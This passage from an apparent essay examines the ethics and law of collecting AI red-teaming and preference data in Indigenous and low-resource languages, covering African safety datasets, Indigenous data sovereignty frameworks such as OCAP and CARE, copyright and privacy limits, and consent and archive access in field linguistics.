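| SAFARI | 410 people interviewed by phone | Linguists, mostly from English notes | Consent form; right to withdraw; pay above the local minimum wage |
| AfriGuard | Grok 3, with checks by native speakers | Google Translate, with corrections by native speakers | Signed consent; pay above the average daily wage |
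| UbuntuGuard | Amplify queries that models expanded | Google Translate, with volunteers checking samples in four languages | No new terms for the original experts |
| Zindi competition | 307 competitors | The competitors | Five prizes, $5,000 in all |

Teams in the competition could have at most four members, so at most 20 people shared the prize money, which came to about $1.19 per published item. Models also did the judging, including on cultural specificity, though evidence from Indian languages gives little reason to trust them on that. None of the five projects reports asking a language community's own institutions for approval.

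More red-teaming data is available for South-East Asian languages. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes SEALSBench, which has 266,000 prompts in nine languages, some local and some translated, and IndoSafety, which also covers regional varieties within Indonesia. A Singaporean team found that adding directly translated training data made its content filter worse. The review compares methods and scores but does not cover who consented to what.

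### What sets this data apart from a story or a word list

A red-teaming set has to show slurs being used against particular groups, not just list them as a dictionary might, and a hostile reader could copy those sentences. Verma and colleagues published thousands of statements that pair named peoples with insults, and asked that the statements be used only to evaluate and improve models. This request places no burden on researchers, but a notice is a weak safeguard for a public file.

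Writing or reading such material can also distress people. Azime and colleagues warned participants about the content and gave them safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support. They also used machine-written prompts, partly to reduce people's contact with the worst material. The drawback is that speakers mostly approve or correct what a model generated. A toxic product sold in a Hausa market will probably not appear in the data if it was absent from Grok 3's training data.

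Authors may also face trouble from outside. Some participants in Uganda, where same-sex relations are a crime, worried about repercussions if they wrote queries about sexual orientation. Anonymity would protect them but would take away the public credit that was part of their reward.

Some prompts help attackers more than others when published. The nurse's fever question would barely help them. A collection like GSMA's is more dangerous because its organisers kept only prompts that reliably produced harmful answers. Restricting release would reduce the danger, but it would also slow down people like the UbuntuGuard team and make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims.

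A less obvious risk is that the data will shame the communities it describes. The Amplify organisers wanted queries like those of typical users, and expected experts to imagine other people's experience where necessary. A doctor in the capital may therefore write down what villagers supposedly believe about albinism or widow inheritance, and name their tribe. Readers may mistake this test query for a fact about the tribe. The project could let members of the group review such entries and remove some. That would take time, and the reviewers might remove true but embarrassing material that it is important for a model to recognise, such as excuses for violence against women.

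Outsiders also misjudge what is harmful. SAFARI's interviewers noticed that stereotypes often became less offensive in English, so a researcher who reads only the translation will tend to underrate how offensive they are. SAFARI's offensiveness scores come from the people who reported the stereotypes, who may not belong to the group concerned, so even local ratings need care. For AfriGuard, three native speakers and a language coordinator voted on the type of harm in each prompt. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it requires several raters per prompt when raters are scarce, and a majority vote hides minority views much as pooled preferences do.

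### Can safety override a refusal?

If the valley's institutions refused to let anyone collect red-teaming prompts in Oravi, a developer could still make a serious argument for going ahead. This case is hypothetical, since the recorded refusals elsewhere mostly concern speech.

The people the model's answers may endanger, such as the baby with the fever, had no part in the refusal. The nurse is willing to write prompts, understands what they are for and will be paid. Her question contains no sacred story or dead relative's voice. If a local council tried to stop her from printing a health warning in Oravi, most people would think it had overstepped. On this view, the developer needs consent from the prompt writers but not collective approval.

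An exception for safety has no natural limit. Judging by the AfriGuard scores, models that know a language better also tend to handle risk better in it, so a developer could claim that almost any Oravi text improves safety, including the recordings and letters that people in the valley most want to keep. The developer would also decide when the exception applied, so it could override any refusal by citing safety, and the right to refuse would offer little protection.

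The developer also helped to create the danger by offering a product that answers in Oravi. It could stop the model from answering in Oravi, or have it respond to medical questions in Oravi by referring people to the clinic. Both options have drawbacks for speakers, who may find the model useful for other things, and nobody can withdraw an open model that has already been downloaded. But a developer that has not tried these options can hardly say it has no choice.

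Much then depends on whether the data is necessary. It can help. When Azime and colleagues trained a small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on their prompts and answers, its score for telling safe from unsafe requests in African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8, and some of its gibberish answers became proper refusals. No one has measured how many people such gains protect from injury. There are also substitutes for such data. One study in Lemofouet and colleagues' review found that translating text into English and then screening it for toxicity worked better than multilingual filters in most low-resource languages. Another trained a filter on nine languages and found that it also worked in languages it wasn't trained on.

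These substitutes work worst for the smallest languages. Abdullahi and colleagues had to drop Tumbuka, a language spoken in Malawi and neighbouring countries, because the machine translations were almost worthless. Oravi translations would probably be no better. The case for collecting data from speakers is therefore strongest for the languages whose communities have the fewest other ways to influence a developer.

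Red-teaming in Hausa hardly conflicts with community control, because no single body represents the language's speakers. A developer can ask individuals for consent, pay them decently and arrange local review. Where a people does have representative institutions and they refuse, safety seems to justify at most a narrow exception. If a speaker reports that the model recommended a poisonous plant, the developer should correct that answer and may use the report only for that purpose, without publishing it. The exception would not cover commissioning thousands of prompts about tribes and taboos on topics chosen outside the community.

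A refusal may also be an objection to the terms. Chenai Chair says in an interview for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that she wants Africans to see tools and resources come out of this work, so that they are "not just dataset collectors". AI Now Institute also quotes her as saying that people whose data others collect are "not sure what it's going to be used for". The developer could meet that objection by promising to use the prompts only for safety, showing the valley's residents the test results and leaving the collection under local control. If it rejects those conditions, its claim that the prompts are urgently needed for safety becomes much harder to believe.

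## Indigenous data sovereignty and its force in law

The developer may ask what entitles a council in the Oravi valley to put conditions on the fever prompts. If the Oravi are an Indigenous people, their answer would start from self-determination, which article 3 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises. This is a people's right to decide its own political status and pursue its own development. Article 13 adds a right to revitalise, use and pass on languages. Article 31 covers control of cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, and of the intellectual property in them.

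Article 31's examples include oral traditions and literatures but not languages, and the Declaration does not mention data. Indigenous organisations and UN experts have argued for extending these articles to cover a file of preference judgements. Their ethical case is good, but little of it would help the council in court.

### Free, prior and informed consent

Several articles of the Declaration call for free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), because a people that cannot refuse has little self-determination. Whoever seeks consent must avoid pressure and manipulation, give the people time to decide in their own way, and tell them who is behind the project, what it is for, what could go wrong and whether the project can be undone. A developer collecting alignment data would have to explain that deleting the data does not undo the training already done with it.

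The articles vary in how much they require. Article 10 prohibits relocating a people without its consent. Articles 19 and 32 oblige states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent to new laws and to projects on Indigenous land, but some governments deny that this amounts to a veto. Article 11 comes closest to covering data because it obliges states to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent.

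These duties fall on states, so a company that collects Oravi judgements without asking the council does not itself breach the Declaration. The Declaration is also not a treaty. A state can commit itself to bringing its laws into line with the Declaration, as Canada did in 2021, but otherwise courts can use it mainly as a guide to interpreting other laws.

### From OCAP to the Sámi principles

First Nations in Canada had a data standard, OCAP, before the Declaration existed. A committee overseeing a First Nations health survey agreed on it in 1998. The First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022), which looks after the standard, describes it as a response to data collection that had not respected First Nations' rights or interests.

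Ownership means that a First Nation owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns personal information. Control extends to every stage of a project. Access means that a First Nation can see data about itself wherever the data is, and decides how outside researchers get access. Possession means physical custody. The acronym began as "OCA", and committee members soon added the P, according to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Our history*. The addition matters because a First Nation that keeps the files can turn down a request itself, instead of relying on whoever keeps them to honour a promise of control.

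Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, published its principles in 2018. They are based on Māori concepts such as *whakapapa* (genealogy, and hence where data came from) and *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship). They emphasize the lasting obligations of data holders more than OCAP does, and they expressly cover data about the Māori language.

The CARE Principles came out of a dispute with the open-data movement. Under the FAIR principles, which a group of scientists published in 2016, research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. A developer could meet all four conditions with a set of Oravi comparisons, without telling anyone in the valley, by posting it on a public site in a standard format with a permanent identifier, a full description and a clear licence. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE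 principles for Indigenous data governance*, object that FAIR concentrates on making data easier to share and ignores history and differences in power.

They responded with CARE, which they meant to work alongside FAIR. A restricted dataset with a public description can satisfy FAIR, but FAIR does not specify who should set the restrictions. Under CARE, an Indigenous people sets them. The Oravi comparisons could therefore satisfy both standards if anyone could find the description and the valley's people decided who received the file.

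CARE has since spread beyond open science. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) describes it as a minimum standard for all Indigenous data, but also calls for support for local frameworks, some of which, such as OCAP, are older. A developer working with a First Nation should therefore start with OCAP and not offer CARE as a substitute.

CARE gives Indigenous Peoples authority over data but does not mention ownership, which the Sámi have added. At a meeting in Hetta, Finland, in April 2024, the Saami Council, which unites Sámi organisations across four countries, adopted the five principles listed in its *Sámi Ownership and Data Access (SODA)*. Four follow CARE, and the fifth gives the Sámi people and their representative institutions a right to own and control their data. The president of the Sámi Parliament of Norway took the same position at the UN in 2025.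 However, three of the five principles refer specifically to research data, so a company could argue that they do not cover its commercial preference data. The stated purpose of the principles is broader and covers any data that the Sámi "have been involved in producing".

### The Expert Mechanism's study

*Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, is the most thorough attempt to connect the Declaration to data. The Mechanism consists of seven independent experts who advise the UN Human Rights Council. Their study defines Indigenous data as data, information or knowledge in any format that is about Indigenous Peoples, comes from them or may affect them, and it includes language as an example. An Oravi speaker's choice between two letters to an aunt would count under this definition, although the experts had censuses,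 health surveys and archives in mind more than alignment data. They also caution that the same rights cannot apply uniformly to every type of data.

The experts want those who collect data to follow FPIC "at all levels", and they extend Indigenous sovereignty to "algorithmic models and artificial intelligence systems". Their footnote for the extension to models cites a submission from IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, which is a weaker basis than a treaty or a court ruling. It is also unclear what sovereignty over a model would mean if Oravi data made up a tiny fraction of its training data. The valley's community could plausibly claim a say in how the model handles Oravi, but a claim over how it writes Portuguese would be hard to justify.

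The study distinguishes sovereignty, which only Indigenous Peoples can exercise over their data, from Indigenous data governance, which companies and governments can adopt. Such governance consists of rules and procedures through which a people decides what data others collect and how they use it. A developer can therefore do a good deal without waiting for a new law.

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples published the final version, *Derecho de los Pueblos Indígenas a los datos* (2025), in August 2025. It still covers language, FPIC and AI models, and it adds a call for the return of data that others have already taken. The call names museums, archives and universities, but its wording covers private bodies generally, so it could include a company with old Oravi recordings. The draft described a right to control data as "implied" in thirteen articles of the Declaration.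 The final text omits that list and makes the stronger claim that the Declaration affirms the right.

Advice No. 18, the list of recommendations attached to the study, advises both states and companies to recognise Indigenous sovereignty over data and to apply CARE wherever a people has no framework of its own. It also advises states to hold AI producers and users accountable for breaches of intellectual property rights. A company that ignores this advice faces no penalty from the Expert Mechanism.

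### The panel of July 2026

The Expert Mechanism held a panel on AI in Geneva on 14 July 2026. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, governments endorsed the principles. Canada affirmed that Indigenous data sovereignty must extend to data, algorithms and systems. Mexico backed CARE and FPIC, and described a draft law on which it plans to consult 16,728 communities. Australia called for clearer redress when AI causes harm, and the European Union supported FPIC and Indigenous data governance. New Zealand's delegate talked about the growth of the Māori economy but did not mention data sovereignty, although Māori experts have done as much as anyone to develop the idea.

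Indigenous speakers were less satisfied. Anne Dennis of the New South Wales Aboriginal Land Council pointed out that Australia had endorsed the Declaration in 2009 but never incorporated it into domestic law. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway wanted FPIC to apply throughout the life of an AI system. The Sámi develop language technology as well as supply data for it, and Storslett hoped that European rules would protect Indigenous rights without hindering that development.

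The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus made the statement most relevant to annotation work. Its *EMRIP19* (2026) rejects the idea that people can give free, prior and informed consent by clicking a box or accepting terms that many of them may not have read or understood. Most annotation platforms obtain consent with such a click. The caucus argues that knowledge is collective, so decisions about its use must follow customary law and collective procedures.

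Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian at McGill University, has found that people who use the term "data sovereignty" agree little on what it means or how to put it into practice. Arista also questions whether knowledge should count as data, since most Indigenous people do not see it as property or as something anyone can sell. This view is hard to reconcile with a movement that claims ownership. One reply is that a people can claim ownership to keep companies out without treating its knowledge as a commodity, much as a family might own a graveyard it would never sell.

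### A preference dataset under CARE

Suppose a developer hires 40 Oravi speakers through a vendor to compare 5,000 pairs of letters, recipes and answers about health. Each rater accepts a form that is good by ordinary standards. It explains the task, the pay, how the company protects her name and how she can stop, and it allows the company to train models on her choices.

The form gives each rater a wage, but CARE's principle of collective benefit requires that the Oravi as a people also share in the value the data creates. The developer would have to agree with them beforehand on what they would receive, such as a model that uses the right pronouns at the clinic or free use of the finished reward model, and later show that they had received it. If the comparisons only made the model more polite in English, the developer would not have met this requirement, however well it paid the raters.

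*Authority to control.* A rater can withdraw only her own choices, whereas the valley's institutions could stop the project or set its rules. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) describes Indigenous Peoples as leaders in the stewardship of their data and in decisions about access. The council would therefore help write the instructions to raters, and might remove a line like NVIDIA's about overlooking small grammatical errors. It would also decide on requests from other companies and keep a copy of the data for the valley's own use. CARE does not specify who speaks for the valley or what happens if a rater agrees but the council refuses.

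*Responsibility.* With an ordinary form, the developer's obligations largely end when it has paid the raters and secured their personal details. Under CARE, it would also have to explain to the valley how it used the data and help Oravi speakers learn to run the collection and test the model themselves. The prompts would come from life in the valley and the instructions would be in Oravi, whereas Meta required its raters to know English. This costs far more than a form, and a developer might reasonably ask for fewer comparisons in return.

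A typical consent form lists risks to the rater, such as distress or a data leak. Under the ethics principle of CARE, people in the valley would also assess risks to the Oravi as a people, including those from later uses. For example, a reward model that recognises convincing letters in Oravi could help a swindler write fraudulent letters to Oravi pensioners. The dataset's description would have to record where the comparisons came from and what restrictions apply, so that later users could not claim to be unaware of them. An open licence that permits any commercial use would be hard to justify unless the Oravi had knowingly agreed to it.

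CARE sets no thresholds for any of this, and nobody can fine a developer that falls short. A company could meet with the council once and publish a paragraph on CARE without changing its practices.

### Copyright and data mining

If the developer carried on, the council's lawyer would probably look at copyright first. Copyright covers original works that somebody has written down or recorded, such as a story, a dictionary or a letter, but not a language's vocabulary, grammar or rules of politeness. Nobody can therefore hold copyright in the respectful pronoun.

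Copyright in recordings and books of a community's language often belongs to outsiders. The producer who arranges a sound recording usually holds the copyright in it, and an author or publisher holds the copyright in a book. A speaker may have rights in her performance or in a story she made up, but she may have signed them away. A traditional story is often too old for copyright or has no known author. A dispute over Lakota teaching materials arose partly from these ownership rules.

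Copyright suits alignment data even less well than it suits recordings. The Oravi letter in a fine-tuning example is probably a protected work, but contracts for annotation work commonly transfer the rights to the client. A two-sentence red-teaming prompt is a borderline case. A preference judgement is a choice between A and B, with too little original expression to protect. The whole collection may qualify for protection, including under a special European database right, but that right goes to whoever invested in making the database, which in this case is the developer.

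Many countries also allow developers to copy protected works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large collections. Under a 2019 European Union directive, research organisations may mine works to which they have lawful access. Others may do so unless the rightsholder has reserved the right, which for online works must be done in a machine-readable form. Japan's broad exception has no such opt-out, but it does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether the copying is fair use.

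Where an opt-out exists, it belongs to the copyright holder. If a foreign Bible society published the Oravi Bible, the society, not the Oravi community, can reserve the right to mine it. A community that publishes its own texts is better placed to opt out, but it has to know about the option and use it before a developer copies the texts.

### Privacy law recognises individuals

Privacy law protects speakers even where copyright does not. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats a recognisable voice as personal data, along with preference judgements that a company can link to a named rater. Speakers and raters can ask for access to their data and, in some circumstances, have it erased.

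The regulation protects living, identifiable individuals. If the vendor removes every trace of the raters' identities, the comparisons fall outside it, even though they still record how the Oravi address their aunts. Relatives cannot use it on behalf of a dead storyteller, although a member state may make its own rules about the dead. The council has no standing as a data subject, because it is not a person and the manners in the dataset are not about any one person. The Expert Mechanism's claim covers both personal and non-personal data, and existing privacy law has no real counterpart to that.

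### Treaties and *taonga*

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted a treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge in May 2024. Patent applicants whose inventions are based on such knowledge must disclose which Indigenous people or local community provided it or, failing that, its source. The treaty could help if a company relied on Oravi knowledge of the nurse's river plant to patent a drug made from it. It hardly applies to preference data, because developers do not patent that data and it usually has nothing to do with genetic resources.

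Even within its field, the treaty gives communities information but no money. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples noted in a draft study that the treaty has no provision for sharing benefits fairly and no general framework for protecting traditional knowledge, though states can revisit both at a later review. It left this criticism out of the final study. In July 2026, advocates for Native American tribes were still urging the United States to ratify the treaty, according to the Native American Rights Fund (NARF).

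The Māori language has a firmer legal basis than most. In the Treaty of Waitangi (1840), the Crown guaranteed Māori their *taonga*, or treasures. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal found that the language was one of these *taonga* and that the Crown had to protect it actively. Parliament made Māori an official language the following year. In 1993 the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, accepted that the Crown had a duty to protect the language, though the Māori claimants lost their case over the sale of broadcasting assets.

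This duty binds the Crown, not private companies. It can support a claim that the government should fund Māori broadcasting or regulate AI training. It would not have let Te Hiku Media sue OpenAI over Whisper, because a *taonga* is not property that its guardians can defend against anyone who copies it.

### National laws on traditional knowledge

Some countries have given communities rights that private companies must respect. The Philippines' Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act (1997) defines free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) as the consensus of all members of a community under its own customary law. Members must reach that consensus free from outside interference, after full disclosure in a language and process they understand. The Act also recognises communities' control over their cultural and intellectual rights, including those in oral traditions and literature. A developer would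 clearly need consent to record a community's epic, but one that paid individuals to choose between two chatbot answers could argue that it was buying opinions, not traditional knowledge.

Kenya's Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Cultural Expressions Act (2016) comes closer to covering language. Its list of cultural expressions includes words, names and symbols as well as stories and poetry, and communities can authorise or prevent their use. However, because the Act protects expressions that are characteristic of a community's cultural identity, it would probably cover a ritual greeting or a praise poem in a fine-tuning set, but probably not the everyday vocabulary around it. Venezuela told the July panel that its constitution protects the collective intellectual property of Indigenous knowledge and bans patents on it, but the patent ban, like the WIPO treaty, is of little use against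 a dataset.

A community may struggle to enforce any such law against a foreign developer that hires emigrants online. Moving the data abroad can also subject it to other countries' laws. One speaker at the panel, a technology founder, warned that the United States can compel companies under its jurisdiction to hand over data stored anywhere. The authorities need a warrant or another legal order, so the speaker exaggerated in saying that this happens without due process. But no such order requires the consent of the people the data came from, which is a good reason to take OCAP's requirement of possession seriously.

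A contract is probably the council's best legal protection. It can cover preference judgements, which copyright does not, and it can specify which court hears disputes and the penalty for a breach. To get one, the council needs something the developer wants and cannot easily obtain elsewhere, such as raters who trust the council. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so if the developer publishes the data, the council has no contractual claim against a stranger who downloads it.

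### Languages whose speakers are not Indigenous

Hausa speakers could use most of these weak legal tools, but they would struggle to claim Indigenous data sovereignty. That claim rests on the self-determination of a people that a state absorbed or colonised and whose institutions survived or can be rebuilt. Nigeria was also colonised, but Hausa is a dominant language across much of its north. If Hausa speakers could invoke the framework just because developers have little Hausa text, speakers of almost any language outside the largest few dozen could too.

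Indigenous bodies have their own reason to resist extending CARE to languages such as Hausa. In 2023 the UN's three mechanisms on Indigenous Peoples' rights, including the Expert Mechanism, asked states to stop grouping Indigenous Peoples with "local communities" because they feared that the looser term would weaken rights Indigenous Peoples had won as peoples. Even a well-meaning developer who applies CARE to Hausa could help reduce a claim about self-government to general guidance on courteous conduct.

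Parts of CARE still make sense for Hausa. A developer can share benefits, explain how it uses the data, train local staff and assess harm with the people affected, without deciding whether they are Indigenous. Authority to control does not carry over, because Hausa speakers have no common institution to exercise it. Kenya's Act offers a different model, which defines a community by features such as common ancestry, culture or language and does not require Indigenous status.

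Many small groups fall between the two cases. Hawrami speakers can invoke article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty. The article protects the right of people in minorities to use their own language, but it does not give them control over what others do with that language. Speakers of Tamasheq have a stronger claim to Indigenous status. The World Amazigh Congress, which represents the Amazigh peoples, including the Tuareg, took part in the July panel as an Indigenous organisation and announced its own AI platform.

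Other speakers came from peoples whose governments deny that they are Indigenous. An Indian member of parliament rejected the government's position that India has no distinct Indigenous peoples. A representative of the Khmer Krom, who live in the Mekong Delta, said that Vietnam classifies them only as an ethnic minority and that AI systems trained on official records will repeat this as fact. The Expert Mechanism relies on self-identification, so it would include these peoples, but a national court would probably apply national law.

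### Sovereignty in the hands of the state

Governments also often invoke "sovereignty", and they can use it against the communities it is supposed to protect. At the July panel, a Russian academic presented language technology as a priority of state policy. The examples included a project, supported by a federal agency, to add 21 languages to the services of Yandex, a Russian technology company. The academic also complained that foreign sanctions restrict Indigenous peoples' access to technology. Speakers of these languages may well benefit from the tools, but the academic did not say whether any of the peoples could have refused.

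The Expert Mechanism's draft study is open to this objection too. It cites as an example of progress an automated system that monitors Indigenous households and land use in the Khanty-Mansi region of Russia. It also cites a government database on Indigenous Peoples in the neighbouring Yamal region, which officials and those peoples agreed to turn into an AI platform. Such systems can direct housing aid to poor reindeer herders, but they also give a government detailed knowledge of a small population that may have little power to object.

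Governments can misuse most rights that belong to groups, so the objection does not show that the idea is wrong. A representative of the Veps, a small people in north-west Russia, told the panel that AI will protect linguistic diversity only if Indigenous peoples take full part in creating and managing it. The Expert Mechanism also reserves sovereignty for the peoples themselves. On that view, the Oravi council must be able to refuse its own government as well as a foreign company. A law that only required Oravi data to stay on servers inside the country would not give the council that power, and it could make the recordings easier for the police to obtain.

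## Consent and access in field linguistics

Before AI developers took an interest, the outsiders who collected language data in places like the Oravi valley were mostly missionaries, explorers and scholars. The law restrained them no more than it would a developer today. Linguists gradually developed their own rules about whom to ask, what to explain and who may hear a recording later, often because a community had objected to something linguists had done.

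### From research on a community to research with it

William Samarin's 1967 fieldwork textbook describes two participants, the linguist and the "informant", who supplies information and judges sentences the linguist proposes. In *Research Models, Community Engagement, and Linguistic Fieldwork*, Czaykowska-Higgins (2009) calls this the linguist-focused model, in which linguists do research for other linguists. Because these linguists answer mainly to their own profession, they can be courteous and pay fairly but still leave the community with nothing it asked for. The informant's role resembles that of a rater who chooses between two letters for a vendor.

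Czaykowska-Higgins, who studies Salish languages in western Canada, contrasts this with research "for, with, and by" community members. They help choose the questions and do some of the work, and the linguist may not be in charge. She took part in such a project with several Salish organisations, but leaves it out of her paper because the story is not hers alone to tell. She declines to recommend one model for everywhere, because political conditions differ even between neighbouring communities.

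In its 2009 ethics statement, the Linguistic Society of America urges linguists to consider how their work affects the wider community as well as the individuals they record. It also acknowledges that some communities regard their language as intellectual property that outsiders should respect. The Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies (AIATSIS) asks for more in its 2020 Code of Ethics, which has four principles: Indigenous self-determination, Indigenous leadership, impact and value, and sustainability and accountability. Leadership in this sense requires more than a community's agreement to an outsider's plan.

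*Collaboration or Participant Observation?* says that collaboration with communities is now so widely accepted that linguists may need to show it to get a grant or a research licence. That gives them a reason to find a community partner even if no one in the community wants a project. *Relatively Ethical* (2009), which draws on fieldwork in Alaska and Indonesia, concludes that standards for engaging communities are not universal.

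### Asking for consent

*Informed consent among analog people in a digital world* (Robinson, 2009) describes a year among the Dupaningan Agta, about 1,400 people who live by fishing, gathering, gardening and hunting in the northern Philippines. Most could not read, their camps had no electricity, and none had used the internet. They liked being recorded, but the consent process bored them and they had little interest in designing research.

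A careful linguist first asks permission to work in a community. According to *A grammar of Kalamang* (Visser 2020), Eline Visser, who studied the Kalamang language in Indonesia, reported to the village head and local authorities on each visit and held a village meeting in 2017. The linguist then has to ask each speaker for consent to be recorded, because the village head's permission does not commit anyone else.

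A written form is a poor way to obtain consent where people cannot read or have learned to distrust paperwork. Robinson's university accepted oral consent from people who could not read. She recommends working from a checklist, because people find it hard to follow a text read aloud. The list covers the purpose of the research, what will happen and for how long, the risks and benefits, confidentiality, whom to contact, and voluntary participation.

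In *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025) describe "gratuitous concurrence", in which Indigenous people agree with a non-Indigenous questioner without having fully understood the question. Even a clear "yes" may therefore be weak evidence of consent. They favour collecting speech through yarning, an Indigenous form of group storytelling and conversation. Yarning might also suit asking for consent, since people could discuss a plan among themselves before anyone had to answer.

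The hardest part of getting consent is explaining a use that the speaker has never seen. Robinson told the Agta that she was writing a dictionary, which they could picture. She asked whether she could "share the recording with my companions", and everyone agreed. She did not mention archives or the internet. She later wished she had asked who should be allowed to see the material: nobody, part of the community, all of it, or everyone.

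The linguist Claire Bowern holds that people who have never used the internet cannot give informed consent to appearing on it. Robinson objects that keeping the material offline also makes the decision for them, and says the Agta liked the idea of others learning their language. She argues that speakers can agree to online publication without understanding the internet, just as they can agree to a grammar without understanding relative clauses.

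That comparison is weak because a storyteller isn't harmed by not knowing what a relative clause is, but if she doesn't know what the internet is, she may not realise that a hostile official can listen to her. Robinson's question about audiences is a better answer, because anyone can understand "everyone" without having seen a computer. In 2009, though, "everyone" still meant people and didn't include automated systems. Angelina McMillan-Major, a computational linguist, told an interviewer at the University of Washington that she did not want the audio of their conversation online, where automated systems could collect her voice to train models.

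A consent conversation today therefore needs to offer a separate choice for each use as well as each audience. An Oravi storyteller might allow teaching and research but refuse to let anyone train a model that imitates her. The nurse who wrote the fever prompt could likewise let a developer test a model with the prompt, but not publish the prompt or pass it to another company.

Robinson argues that agreeing to publication before anyone knows what the result will look like is very different from agreeing after seeing the material. She suggests that the linguist return to the village with a mock-up of the web page on a laptop. In *Not always about you*, Liu, Richardson and colleagues (2022) want speakers to receive copies of everything and to have at least a share in the copyright, which their descendants would inherit. Speakers should also be able to remove gossip or culturally sensitive passages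 before anyone else gets a copy.

Researchers and consultants who work together for a year can also bargain. Robinson's main consultant got her to promise that his family would not go hungry and that she would buy a water buffalo when she left. She kept both promises.

### Who may open a recording

A recording usually outlasts the relationship between the speaker and the person who made it. Language archives try to preserve the conditions the speaker set by giving each item its own rule on who may see or use it, a system called graded access.

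At the Endangered Languages Archive, now in Berlin, a depositor can open an item to everyone, limit it to registered users, or require each person to request access. The Archive of the Indigenous Languages of Latin America (AILLA), at the University of Texas, developed four levels of access. An item could be open, protected by a password, closed until a certain date, or available only with a named person's permission. The password could come with a hint that community members would understand. The Pacific and Regional Archive for Digital Sources in Endangered Cultures, in Australia, lets depositors leave items open to users who accept its general conditions, or close them and set other conditions.

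The depositor sets the access rule for an item in the archive and is usually the linguist. The rule therefore matches the speakers' wishes only as well as the linguist recorded them. The depositor can normally change the rule later, but a speaker or a speaker's grandchild has to persuade the depositor to change it or ask the archive to take the item down.

Archives encourage depositors to name someone who can decide on access after their death. If a depositor names no one, the archive must either decide itself or leave the item closed, perhaps permanently. A restriction meant to protect a community can then prevent a family from hearing a recording of its own grandmother, because the depositor whose permission it needs has died. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) reports a general feeling among the people interviewed that communities should have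 access to the data and the results, and criticises documentation projects that close their data even to speakers. Naming a community institution as successor would help the Sámi, but Hawrami speakers have no obvious institution to name.

The rules also cover human listeners more fully than use by machines. The Australian archive PARADISEC describes on its blog putting a field recording through speech recognition, correcting the transcript and running that through a machine translator for Bislama, a language of Vanuatu. This could save linguists and communities years of typing. But a depositor who chose "open" twenty years ago was deciding who could listen, and probably did not consider whether a company could train a model on the speaker's voice.

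### Disputes over writing a language down

Access rules make sense only if people want a record. Linguists and Hopi collaborators, including the scholar Emory Sekaquaptewa, worked for more than a decade on the Hopi dictionary, which has about 30,000 entries. Kenneth Hill, its chief editor, recounted in 2002 that the tribe's Cultural Preservation Office objected when the book was nearly ready. Officials disputed who would own it and disliked selling the language to anyone who could pay for a copy. After negotiations, the University of Arizona Press published the dictionary in 1998.

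Hopi speakers had helped to make the dictionary, and many Hopi wanted it for teaching. Their participation did not settle whether the tribe had agreed. The same question of collective consent arises when a vendor hires 40 willing raters. The late objection also left both sides with bad choices, since the tribe could stop publication only by wasting years of work by its own members.

Some Pueblo communities in New Mexico do not allow outsiders, or sometimes anyone, to write their languages. At Jemez Pueblo, people pass on their language, Towa, orally. Where a language carries religious knowledge, its speakers need to control who learns it, and a written text can reach people they did not choose to teach. Research is sometimes still possible under such restrictions. *Comparative accounts of linguistic fieldwork as ethical exercises* describes a long collaboration with a tribe that limits the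 circulation of its language materials and shapes what the linguist may investigate.

If a community objects to having its language written down, a developer who offered to "preserve" the language by commissioning fine-tuning examples would be offering to create the text the community had refused. A better consent form would not resolve that objection.

### Whose decision is it to keep a language?

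Linguists have also disagreed over whether they should try to save languages. In 1992 Ken Hale and six colleagues published a set of essays on endangered languages in the journal *Language*. One of them, Michael Krauss, warned that as many as 90% of the world's languages could be dead or doomed within a century, and called on linguists to change their priorities.

The phonetician Peter Ladefoged replied later that year that it was paternalistic for linguists to assume they knew what was best for a community. He described a speaker of Dahalo, a small language in Kenya, who seemed proud that his sons had gone to school and now spoke only Swahili. Ladefoged asked, "Who am I to say that he was wrong?" He thought a linguist's job was to lay out the facts and leave the choice to the speakers.

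Nancy Dorian, who had spent decades studying a dying variety of Scottish Gaelic, answered in 1993 that laying out the facts is a political act too. Parents often give up a language because others despise it or because it keeps them poor, and their grandchildren may bitterly regret the loss.

Later fieldwork gives some support to both. Robinson could convince only one Agta person that the language was in serious danger, and the others had more pressing worries about land and food. Zhang, Frey and Bansal (2022) work to revive Cherokee, but in *How can NLP Help Revitalize Endangered Languages?* they draw on Ladefoged to argue that nobody should blame Indigenous people for putting survival first. Liu and colleagues, however, mention communities with no fluent speakers left that are relearning their languages from old written records, which would not exist if earlier linguists had abandoned their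 work.

Dorian's argument justifies recording a language when its speakers are willing, so that their grandchildren have a choice. It doesn't justify overriding a refusal, because the grandchildren might equally regret that outsiders had taken the language. It also gives little support to a company that wants to train a model on the recordings, since a sealed archive would keep the choice open without any training.

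### The same criticism reaches language technology

Around 2020, researchers began to direct this criticism at language technology. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), Steven Bird criticized researchers for assuming that every community wants the same tools and that those tools will keep its language alive. Lane Schwartz argued in 2022 that Indigenous languages are not merely very low-resource languages, and urged the field's main professional association to adopt an ethical framework for working with them.

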